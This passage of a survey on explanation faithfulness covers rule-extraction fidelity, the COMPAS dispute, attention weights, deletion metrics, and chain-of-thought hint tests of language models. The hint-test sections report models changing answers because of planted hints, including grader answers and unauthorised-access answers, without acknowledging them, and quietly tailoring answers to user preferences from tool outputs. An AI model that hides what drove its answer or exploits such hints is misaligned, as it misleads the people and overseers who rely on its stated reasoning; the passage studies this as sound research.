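The rule's fidelity is 100%, and a larger test set from the same hospital would not change that. But a doctor who reads the rule would expect the network's answer to change if a patient stopped taking the tablets, and it wouldn't. Changing one feature while keeping the other fixed would reveal this difference between the network and the rule, as would testing them at a hospital where the two features don't always coincide. If 10% of patients there had the diagnosis but took no tablets, and the features matched for everyone else, fidelity would fall to 90%.

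Trepan's invented cases would probably have exposed this rule. Trepan draws each feature separately, so with these frequencies 42% of its invented patients (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) would have one feature without the other. Cases that never occur in practice lowered Trepan's fidelity on the telephone-fault task, but they can show which features a network depends on.

Zhou kept fidelity as a criterion for people who want to understand a network, assuming that rules which replicate its behaviour show how it works. The tablets rule is a counterexample if "behaviour" means the network's answers on a test set. Craven defined the task more modestly, as finding a description that approximates the network's predictive behaviour, and the tablets rule does this perfectly at this hospital.

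Agreement on every possible input, which Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules guarantees, is much stronger evidence. If the network's answer depends on a feature, there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different answers. A rule set that ignores the feature gives both inputs the same answer, so it disagrees with the network on one of them. Agreement on every input therefore rules out the mistake about the tablets.

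Agreement with a network's outputs does not show which intermediate steps the network uses. Suppose two networks answer "yes" when exactly one of A and B is true, and so agree on all four inputs. The first has a hidden unit for "A or B" and another for "A and B", and subtracts the second from the first. The second network has hidden units for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and adds them. Removing the second hidden unit turns the first network into a test for "A or B" and the other into a test for "A but not B". An engineer who plans to modify a network needs to know which of these it is, and cannot find out by comparing outputs.

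### Rudin's objections

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should not rely on a second model to explain an opaque one. She has one main objection for cases where the two models disagree and another for cases where they agree.

Her first objection is that an explanation can't match its model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. People who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can't know whether to trust either the explanation or the model.

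NN2Rules produces rules that match a network perfectly, so Rudin's claim that explanations can't do this is too strong. But exact rules may be far too long to read. If they are short, Rudin would advise using them and discarding the network, which is reasonable. Her objection then applies to short, inexact rules, and how serious it is depends on how people use them. Someone explaining a single decision can easily check whether the rules give the network's answer in that case, but someone reading the rules as an overview of the network gets no warning of where they are wrong.

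The second objection is harder to answer because it concerns cases where the outputs match. Rudin's example is predicting recidivism, or whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most models for this use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation model could match the outputs fairly well while giving a defendant's race as the reason for the prediction. That explanation would badly mislead a judge or defendant about how the original model works.

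Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. She mainly recommends using a readable model from the start. As an example, she prints a list of three rules that a program named CORELS learned directly from data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many US courts use.

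### What does COMPAS depend on?

COMPAS is also Rudin's real-world example of the second objection. Its formula is a trade secret, so outsiders have had to infer what it depends on from its scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a statistical test to try to separate the effect of race from those of criminal history, later offences, age and gender. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a score predicting a future crime of any kind, and 77% more likely to receive one indicating a higher risk of violent crime. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

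Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that ProPublica fitted a model containing race to the scores and then treated the model's features as those of COMPAS. They also say the model assumed that age has a linear effect. The company's guide gave a formula that was linear in age, but in the Broward County data the lowest general risk score at each age falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. A straight line fitted to such a curve is too low for the youngest defendants, and black defendants in these data were younger on average. A regression can therefore make up part of the shortfall by giving race a weight, even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

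They then subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the scores and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as a feature. The table gives the root mean square error of each model.

| Model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
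| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

Including race reduced the models' error in all eight comparisons, but only by 1.5% to 3%. Rudin and colleagues therefore suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

Their own argument implies that a good approximation without race doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race, just as a good approximation with race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses it. They also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score, and they expected these to be closely related to race. Adding race might have improved the approximation slightly because it stood in for those missing items. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could check the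 reconstruction.

Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that COMPAS may well transform age nonlinearly, as they had guessed. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and her colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history, which their first analysis had largely missed. That analysis therefore had the same problem they had identified in ProPublica's work, despite using good data and flexible models.

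None of this affects ProPublica's separate finding that white defendants were more often wrongly labelled as low risk. That finding compares scores with what people later did, so it holds or fails regardless of which features produced the scores. (Rudin and colleagues reject it as evidence of bias for a different reason, that it doesn't adjust for age and criminal history.)

### The defence of approximate explanations

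Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that explanations made after the fact only approximate a model's process, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. People rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false.

They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the influential parts of the X-ray. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

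The second experiment bears more directly on faithfulness. Someone who believed the tablets rule would fail this kind of test, because they would predict a change in the output that doesn't happen. The radiologists' improvement is good evidence that highlighting was useful, but they could have improved without any insight into the system.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar comparison with idealised scientific models, but adds a condition. It holds that approximations keep their value for understanding if they yield testable predictions and people remain aware of where and how they depart from the truth. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows what the model leaves out and roughly when it will matter. The doctor with the tablets rule doesn't know anything is wrong, and a fidelity of 100% gives no reason to check. The comparison with physics therefore answers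 Rudin's first objection, since a known error rate need not make rules useless, but it answers the second only if someone has checked which features the model uses.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Language researchers faced the same problem with explanations that highlight the important words in a text. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized their colleagues for often conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a recidivism prediction with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

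Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers shouldn't ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation. People can judge only whether the explanation matches their own idea of a good reason. For a similar reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject judging explanations by comparison with correct answers supplied by people. An explanation should be faithful whether the model is right or wrong, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may look like a bad explanation.

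Better performance by users, including the radiologists, doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had no connection with how the model worked.

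Their argument still allows for tests by people who know how a model works because they built it. A researcher can construct a network that uses the diagnosis and ignores the tablets, then check whether an extraction method identifies the right feature. This tests the method against a known answer, so it doesn't depend on anyone finding the explanation convincing. A correct result shows only that the method works on networks of that kind.

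Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the use of fidelity assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is fairly safe to infer different reasoning from different predictions, since rules that give a different answer from the network can't be a complete account of how the network reached its answer. But two models can make the same predictions and reason differently, as the two networks that test for exactly one of A and B do. Low fidelity is therefore good evidence that rules are unfaithful, while high fidelity shows only that they match the network's outputs on the cases tested, and how demanding that test is depends on the cases.

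Comprehensibility is different from plausibility. Pazzani and colleagues' dementia rule treats not knowing the date as a sign of health. If a network had learned that pattern, a rule reporting it would be readable and faithful but implausible. People can also accept an explanation that tells them nothing. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as real ones.

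Recent work still pairs fidelity with size. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a model of low complexity that closely approximates an opaque one on a suitable region of inputs, where complexity is a measure such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree. The tablets rule has one condition and makes no errors on the hospital's own patients, so it meets this definition as well as any rule could if the region is limited to them. It doesn't meet the definition if the region includes patients with only one of the two features.

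Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to the habit of declaring a method unfaithful after finding one counterexample. An explanation that is simpler than its model has to lose some information, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some groups of inputs but not for others. Johansson and colleagues estimated fidelity separately for the group of inputs at each leaf of a tree, but their estimates measure only agreement with the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg left open what to measure instead.

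### Attention weights

The best-known dispute about faithfulness concerned a part of the network itself. Many language networks turn each word of a text into a list of numbers, or state, and then combine the states using attention weights. If word *t* has state *h*ₜ and weight *α*ₜ, and the weights add up to 1, the network bases its output on

*h* = Σₜ *α*ₜ*h*ₜ.

Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the result as showing which words influenced the model's output. Because the weights are part of the model's calculation, they seem a safer guide than rules fitted afterwards.

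Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on tasks such as classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on how sensitive the output is to the word and the other on how much the output changes when the word is left out. On the classification tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and the sensitivity measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for networks that read a text in both directions, and from 0.65 to 0.81 for simpler networks that process each word separately.

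Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights, leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", from "what a waste of time". Different weights, emphasising "was", gave the same output, a 1% probability that the review was positive. A reader shown the second set of weights would have drawn a different and rather odd conclusion about the model.

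Their explanation is that a network which reads in both directions mixes information from the whole text into each word's state. If the states at "was" and "waste" both encode that the review is negative, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the average. In some cases, such as identifying diabetic patients, a few telling words usually determined the decision, and changing the weights did change the output.

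Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the altered weights were artificial. A trained part of the network computes the weights, and nobody had shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. The average review in one data set has 179 words, so a search for alternative weights can adjust 179 numbers while preserving only one output. They added that an explanation can be useful even if others are possible.

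Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that networks with all attention weights fixed to be equal did almost as well on the two news tasks, so attention could explain little there. For the remaining tasks, they trained whole networks to copy the original's outputs while using different attention weights. The outputs differed from the original's by only 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points on average, although the weights were far apart. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should make anyone looking for a single faithful account in the weights hesitate, but found that Jain and Wallace's search had made the weights seem considerably easier to change than they were.

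Finally, they gave the weights from different sources to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
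| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three tasks and nearly matched the best on the fourth, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But the test measures whether the simple network answers correctly, so it shows that the weights pick out words useful for the task, not that the original network relied on those words. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standards, this is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

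The copied networks are also weaker evidence against attention than they seem. Two networks with the same outputs may work differently, like the two that test for exactly one of A and B, so different weights could correctly describe each. Jain and Wallace avoided this problem when they changed the weights within a single network. For many texts, that network's output hardly depended on where the weight fell, even if the network would never have produced the altered weights itself. They had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether a high weight means that a word was responsible for the output.

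Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar view in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by altering attention weights in trained text classifiers. They found that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of parts of the input but is not a fail-safe indicator.

These experiments used recurrent networks, which other designs have since replaced, but the same caution applies to newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes produce a word despite an instruction not to. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% either way, so the attention pattern couldn't distinguish failure from success. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, which doesn't directly indicate what information the model uses.

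### Deleting the words that are supposed to matter

If an explanation claims that certain words produced an output, removing them should change it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores for a benchmark of seven language data sets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer for text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation selects. Then

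comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the explanation selects the words "waste of time". The probability drops to 0.35 without those words and to 0.80 with only those words, so comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the selected words alone should produce nearly the same probability as the full review.

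The two scores detect different failures. Suppose the review also contains "awful", and either phrase alone is enough for a probability of 0.90. Deleting "waste of time" then leaves the probability unchanged, so comprehensiveness is zero even though the phrase is sufficient. That score is fair if the explanation is meant to list everything the model used, but misleading if it is meant to give one adequate reason.

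When a method ranks all the words, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. The table gives the scores for film reviews and for FEVER, a task of checking claims against source texts. LIME, one of the methods, alters a text many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Scores in the "human agreement" column are higher when the words that people marked rank near the top.

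| Task and method | Human agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews, random ranking | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER, attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| FEVER, LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| FEVER, random ranking | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On film reviews, attention agreed best with people, but LIME did better on both deletion scores. On FEVER, attention was barely better than a random ranking on any of the three measures. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven data sets, but had lower comprehensiveness than both LIME and a gradient-based method on all seven. A researcher who judged the three methods by showing readers highlighted texts would often have chosen the least faithful one, as measured by comprehensiveness.

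Deletion also has a weakness, because a text with words missing is unlike the texts the model was trained on. The model's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the text no longer makes sense. In the benchmark's task of answering yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the model was on average 15 percentage points more confident when it was given only LIME's top-ranked words than when it was given the whole passage. Those words are unlikely to be better evidence than the whole passage, so the higher confidence may come from the unusual input.

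Deleting random words also damages the text, so a method's margin over a random ranking is more informative than its raw score. For comprehensiveness on FEVER, that margin is 0.178 for LIME and 0.003 for attention. Even this comparison may favour LIME, because LIME fits its simple model to altered texts similar to those used in the test. Another remedy is to retrain the original model on texts with the words removed, so that the test texts resemble its training data. But retraining produces a different model, which may rely on a given word more or less than the original did.

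The objection also applies to the hospital example, because the data contain no patients with the diagnosis but no tablets. It matters little there, since the network's output for such a patient directly shows that the network depends on the diagnosis, whether or not the case is typical. The cause of a change in confidence is much harder to identify when the input is a long text.

Removing whole sentences instead of words may reduce the problem. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and gives each sentence an attention weight. The paper accepts Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that the weights offer partial transparency, and checks them by removing the highest-weighted sentences and seeing how the predictions change. A case description missing a few sentences is still readable, and much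 closer to an ordinary document than one missing half its words.

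## How are explanations of language models tested?

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and it can write an explanation of its own answer in fluent prose. Researchers call the steps it writes before an answer its chain of thought, and the reasons it writes afterwards a post-hoc explanation. Neither requires rule extraction. A 1990s rule set could be too long to read, but it came from the network's weights or its recorded answers. A language model's explanation is easy to read whether or not it is true of the model, so counting its parts is almost no help in judging its quality.

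### Why a convincing explanation proves little

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that a model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful, because training favours only plausibility. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they produce the kinds of reasons people give. Developers then train them further on ratings from people, who can reward an explanation for being coherent but can't check it against the model's computation.

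In one example, a model judges whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. It answers that the sentence is plausible because throw-ins are common in football. When the two answer options are swapped, it answers that the sentence is implausible because midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins. Many readers would accept either explanation, but neither mentions the order of the options.

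Agarwal and colleagues also imagine a model that predicts epilepsy. Its explanations list blood counts and hormone levels, but its predictions actually depend on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor would have no reason to question these explanations. A student learning what 5! means, however, needs to see the multiplication, even if the model memorised the answer.

This argument rests on illustrations rather than measurement, but there is some evidence for it. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had people rate the plausibility of four explanations per question, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the ratings with how well each explanation let a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. The correlation was about 0.01, although the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.39.

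*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and a faithfulness score, on a small sample and with GPT-4o as the rater. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the 2024 paper compares models, while the earlier work compares explanations of the same question. Better models may write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, but the more convincing of two explanations isn't necessarily the more faithful one.

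### The hint test

Nobody knows the true reasons for most of a language model's answers, so researchers plant a reason and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading patterns to their prompts, such as always making the first option the answer. The patterns changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the patterns in their chains of thought.

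Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a typical modern version:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which it does.

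The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested models trained to write long chains of thought. It used six kinds of hint on questions from two collections, one on many academic subjects and the other on graduate-level science. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length is not evidence that it is faithful. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

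Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a hint that only rearranged the options. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's number of active parameters explained little of the difference.

These rates depend heavily on the method for judging whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Young scored the same cases in two ways. In one, a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the cases. In the other, a search for telltale words came first, and a panel of three other models judged the remaining cases.

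| Hint | Single judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion was the hint that models acknowledged most often according to the word search, but second least often according to the judge. This is probably because the word search counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

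DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the single judge, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could all have contributed. A model's score, such as 25%, therefore depends on the hints and the judge used, so comparing scores between studies is risky.

The rates also apply to the chain of thought, which users may never read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints influenced 12 models with public weights. The models acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone reading only the final answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases.

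Step 3 can include cases where the hint had no effect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and argues against treating a single run as definitive. On a question with four options, a model that switches its answer at random has a one-in-three chance of choosing the hinted one. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem with open-ended questions, where a chance match is much less likely. It also keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

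### Hints that arrive by other routes

A model that works as an agent reads emails, files and web pages as well as the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the faithfulness of a chain of thought depends on which of these sources a cue comes from. The researchers used questions with no obvious right answer, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue revealed a preference, for instance that the user was liberal or conservative, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

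The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as a browsing history, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The experiment covered 15 models with public weights, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All 15 disclosed the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

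The disclosure rate alone can mislead, because it leaves out how often a model follows the cue. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated

unreported influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate).

If one model follows 10% of cues and discloses 25% of those cases, its unreported influence is 7.5%. A second model that follows 50% and discloses 80% would have a higher unreported influence, 10%, even though it discloses a larger share of cases. In the experiment, unreported influence was higher for cues from tools on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

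A separate language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then read the transcripts and scored how far each answer had been tailored. With the chain of thought included, it scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the chain of thought lowered this by only one or two percentage points for cues in the user's message and made no clear difference for cues from tools.

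### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many numbers, so an explanation of a few sentences has to leave things out. It could describe real steps in the reasoning and still omit the hint.

On three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test for every task and type of hint, which reproduced the usual result. Some of these failures passed other tests. One test replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain was contributing to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the failures passed this test. Another test trains the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For one of the three models, at least half of the failures this test could be applied to passed it.

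They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain of thought. Let *x* be the question and *c* the chain written for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the versions with the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over questions, then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the model receives the original question with the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though none of this reasoning acknowledged the hint. The written reasoning therefore influenced the models' answers.

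Zaman and Srivastava's remaining argument is weaker. They generated many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model at *k* = 16. But if every chain is equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per chain is enough to produce that result, and a reader who sees one chain would usually find no mention of the hint. For two subtler kinds of hint, generating more chains hardly increased the chance of a mention for the small models.

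Their judge also found only 31% of the acknowledgements, and only 36% of those it reported were real. They repeated the first two tests on chains with no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

Whether an omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a colleague's guess in a patient's notes leads a model to a diagnosis, but its chain of thought discusses only symptoms. Those symptoms may have contributed to the answer, but a doctor checking whether the model reached it independently needs to know about the guess. The hint test is a fair way to check whether explanations report that kind of influence, but a poor measure of faithfulness as a whole. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that verdicts on faithfulness can vary across tasks and models because each test relies on different assumptions.

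A planted hint is also unlike most of what influences a model. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) instead altered concepts already in a question and estimated how much each one affected the answer. Matton then compared these effects with the concepts that the model's explanations implied were influential, and found that some explanations hid the influence of social bias.

### Can a reader predict the model's next answer?

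Chen and colleagues proposed testing explanations for counterfactual simulatability, the extent to which an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to new, related questions. This test needs no planted hint. In their example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer.

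Let *C* be the set of new questions for which the explanation implies an answer, *h*(*x*) the reader's prediction for question *x*, and *o*(*x*) the model's actual answer. The main score is

precision = share of questions in *C* for which *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*).

This closely resembles fidelity, with a reader's predictions in place of a rule set's answers. But a reader has to understand an explanation to predict anything from it, whereas a program can apply 322 rules without understanding them. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model's raw weights, which describe the model perfectly but are useless to a human reader. An explanation therefore scores well only if it is both true of the model's behaviour and comprehensible, and a low score alone doesn't show which is missing.

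When people read the explanations, precision on yes/no questions was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Although the model writes a chain of thought before it answers, chains of thought were no more precise overall than post-hoc explanations.

Precision leaves out questions for which the explanation implies no answer, much as Thrun's proved rules gave no answer outside the cases they covered. On the yes/no task, this excluded about four in ten of the new questions. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second score, generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions in *C*. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question scores low. Generality had almost no correlation with precision.

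A reader may also predict correctly from common sense, without help from the explanation. Later studies therefore ask for each prediction twice, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the two accuracies into a single score:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

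If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the uninformed reader's accuracy in place of chance agreement. It also resembles the test for Michie's criterion, which measures a gain over having no explanation. Mayne and colleagues themselves compare a model's explanations to the simple models that LIME fits.

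Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets, one of them on heart disease. Five language models read each explanation and predicted how the tested model would answer a new question, which differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, with gains from 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

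### When a language model replaces the reader

Mayne and colleagues used language models instead of people as readers, so their gains measure how useful the explanations are to other language models. Chen and colleagues had some support for using a model in place of people, since GPT-4's predictions agreed with people's predictions about as well as people agreed with one another.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both kinds of reader and found that explanations improved the predictions of both. The gain depended on how the researchers altered the questions and on the reader's ability. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger model already predicted more answers without help. The same explanation can therefore score very differently with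 different readers, as expected of any measure that includes comprehensibility.

The substitute reader may also ignore the explanation and solve the problem itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used test sets in which the explained model was right half the time, so a reader that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several data sets, language models scored over 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They evidently made many of the same mistakes as the explained model without seeing any of its answers. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly.

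Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because the reader then has to work out what "Class 1" means and an explanation can help just by revealing it. Poché and colleagues made up an explanation that only named the predicted class, and it outscored every real method of the same type. They recommend including such a baseline and using more of the cases that the explained model gets wrong. Towell and Shavlik's separate figures for a network's mistakes served a similar purpose.

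In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took their test cases from real conversations. One user had asked Gemma 3 about a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused nearly all the errors.

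They used a large collection of such edits to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them as cause and effect. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method that gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions, so success on the hint test may not carry over to ordinary use.

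### Scoring a circuit

Some researchers skip the model's own account and look for a circuit, a small part of the network that performs a particular task. Wang and colleagues set the pattern in 2022 with a circuit in the small language model GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Let *F* be a score on the task, *M* the whole model and *C* the circuit. They proposed three criteria:

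- Faithfulness: the circuit performs like the whole model, so *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*).
- Completeness: removing any set of parts *K* from the circuit has the same result as removing it from the model, so *F*(*C* without *K*) is close to *F*(*M* without *K*).
- Minimality: the circuit has no superfluous parts, so for each part there is some set *K* whose removal makes that part matter to the score.

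"Faithfulness" here means agreement in performance, which makes it closer to fidelity than to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. But a circuit is part of the network, unlike a rule set, which only describes it. If the circuit still does the task when the rest of the network is disabled, those parts can produce the result. Matching outputs from a separate rule set would not show this.

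Minimality resembles the preference for small rule sets, but completeness has no counterpart among the 1990s criteria. Suppose two parts of a network can each do the same job, and a circuit contains only one of them. The circuit is faithful and small, but it is incomplete, because removing that part breaks the circuit but not the whole model, where the other part takes over.

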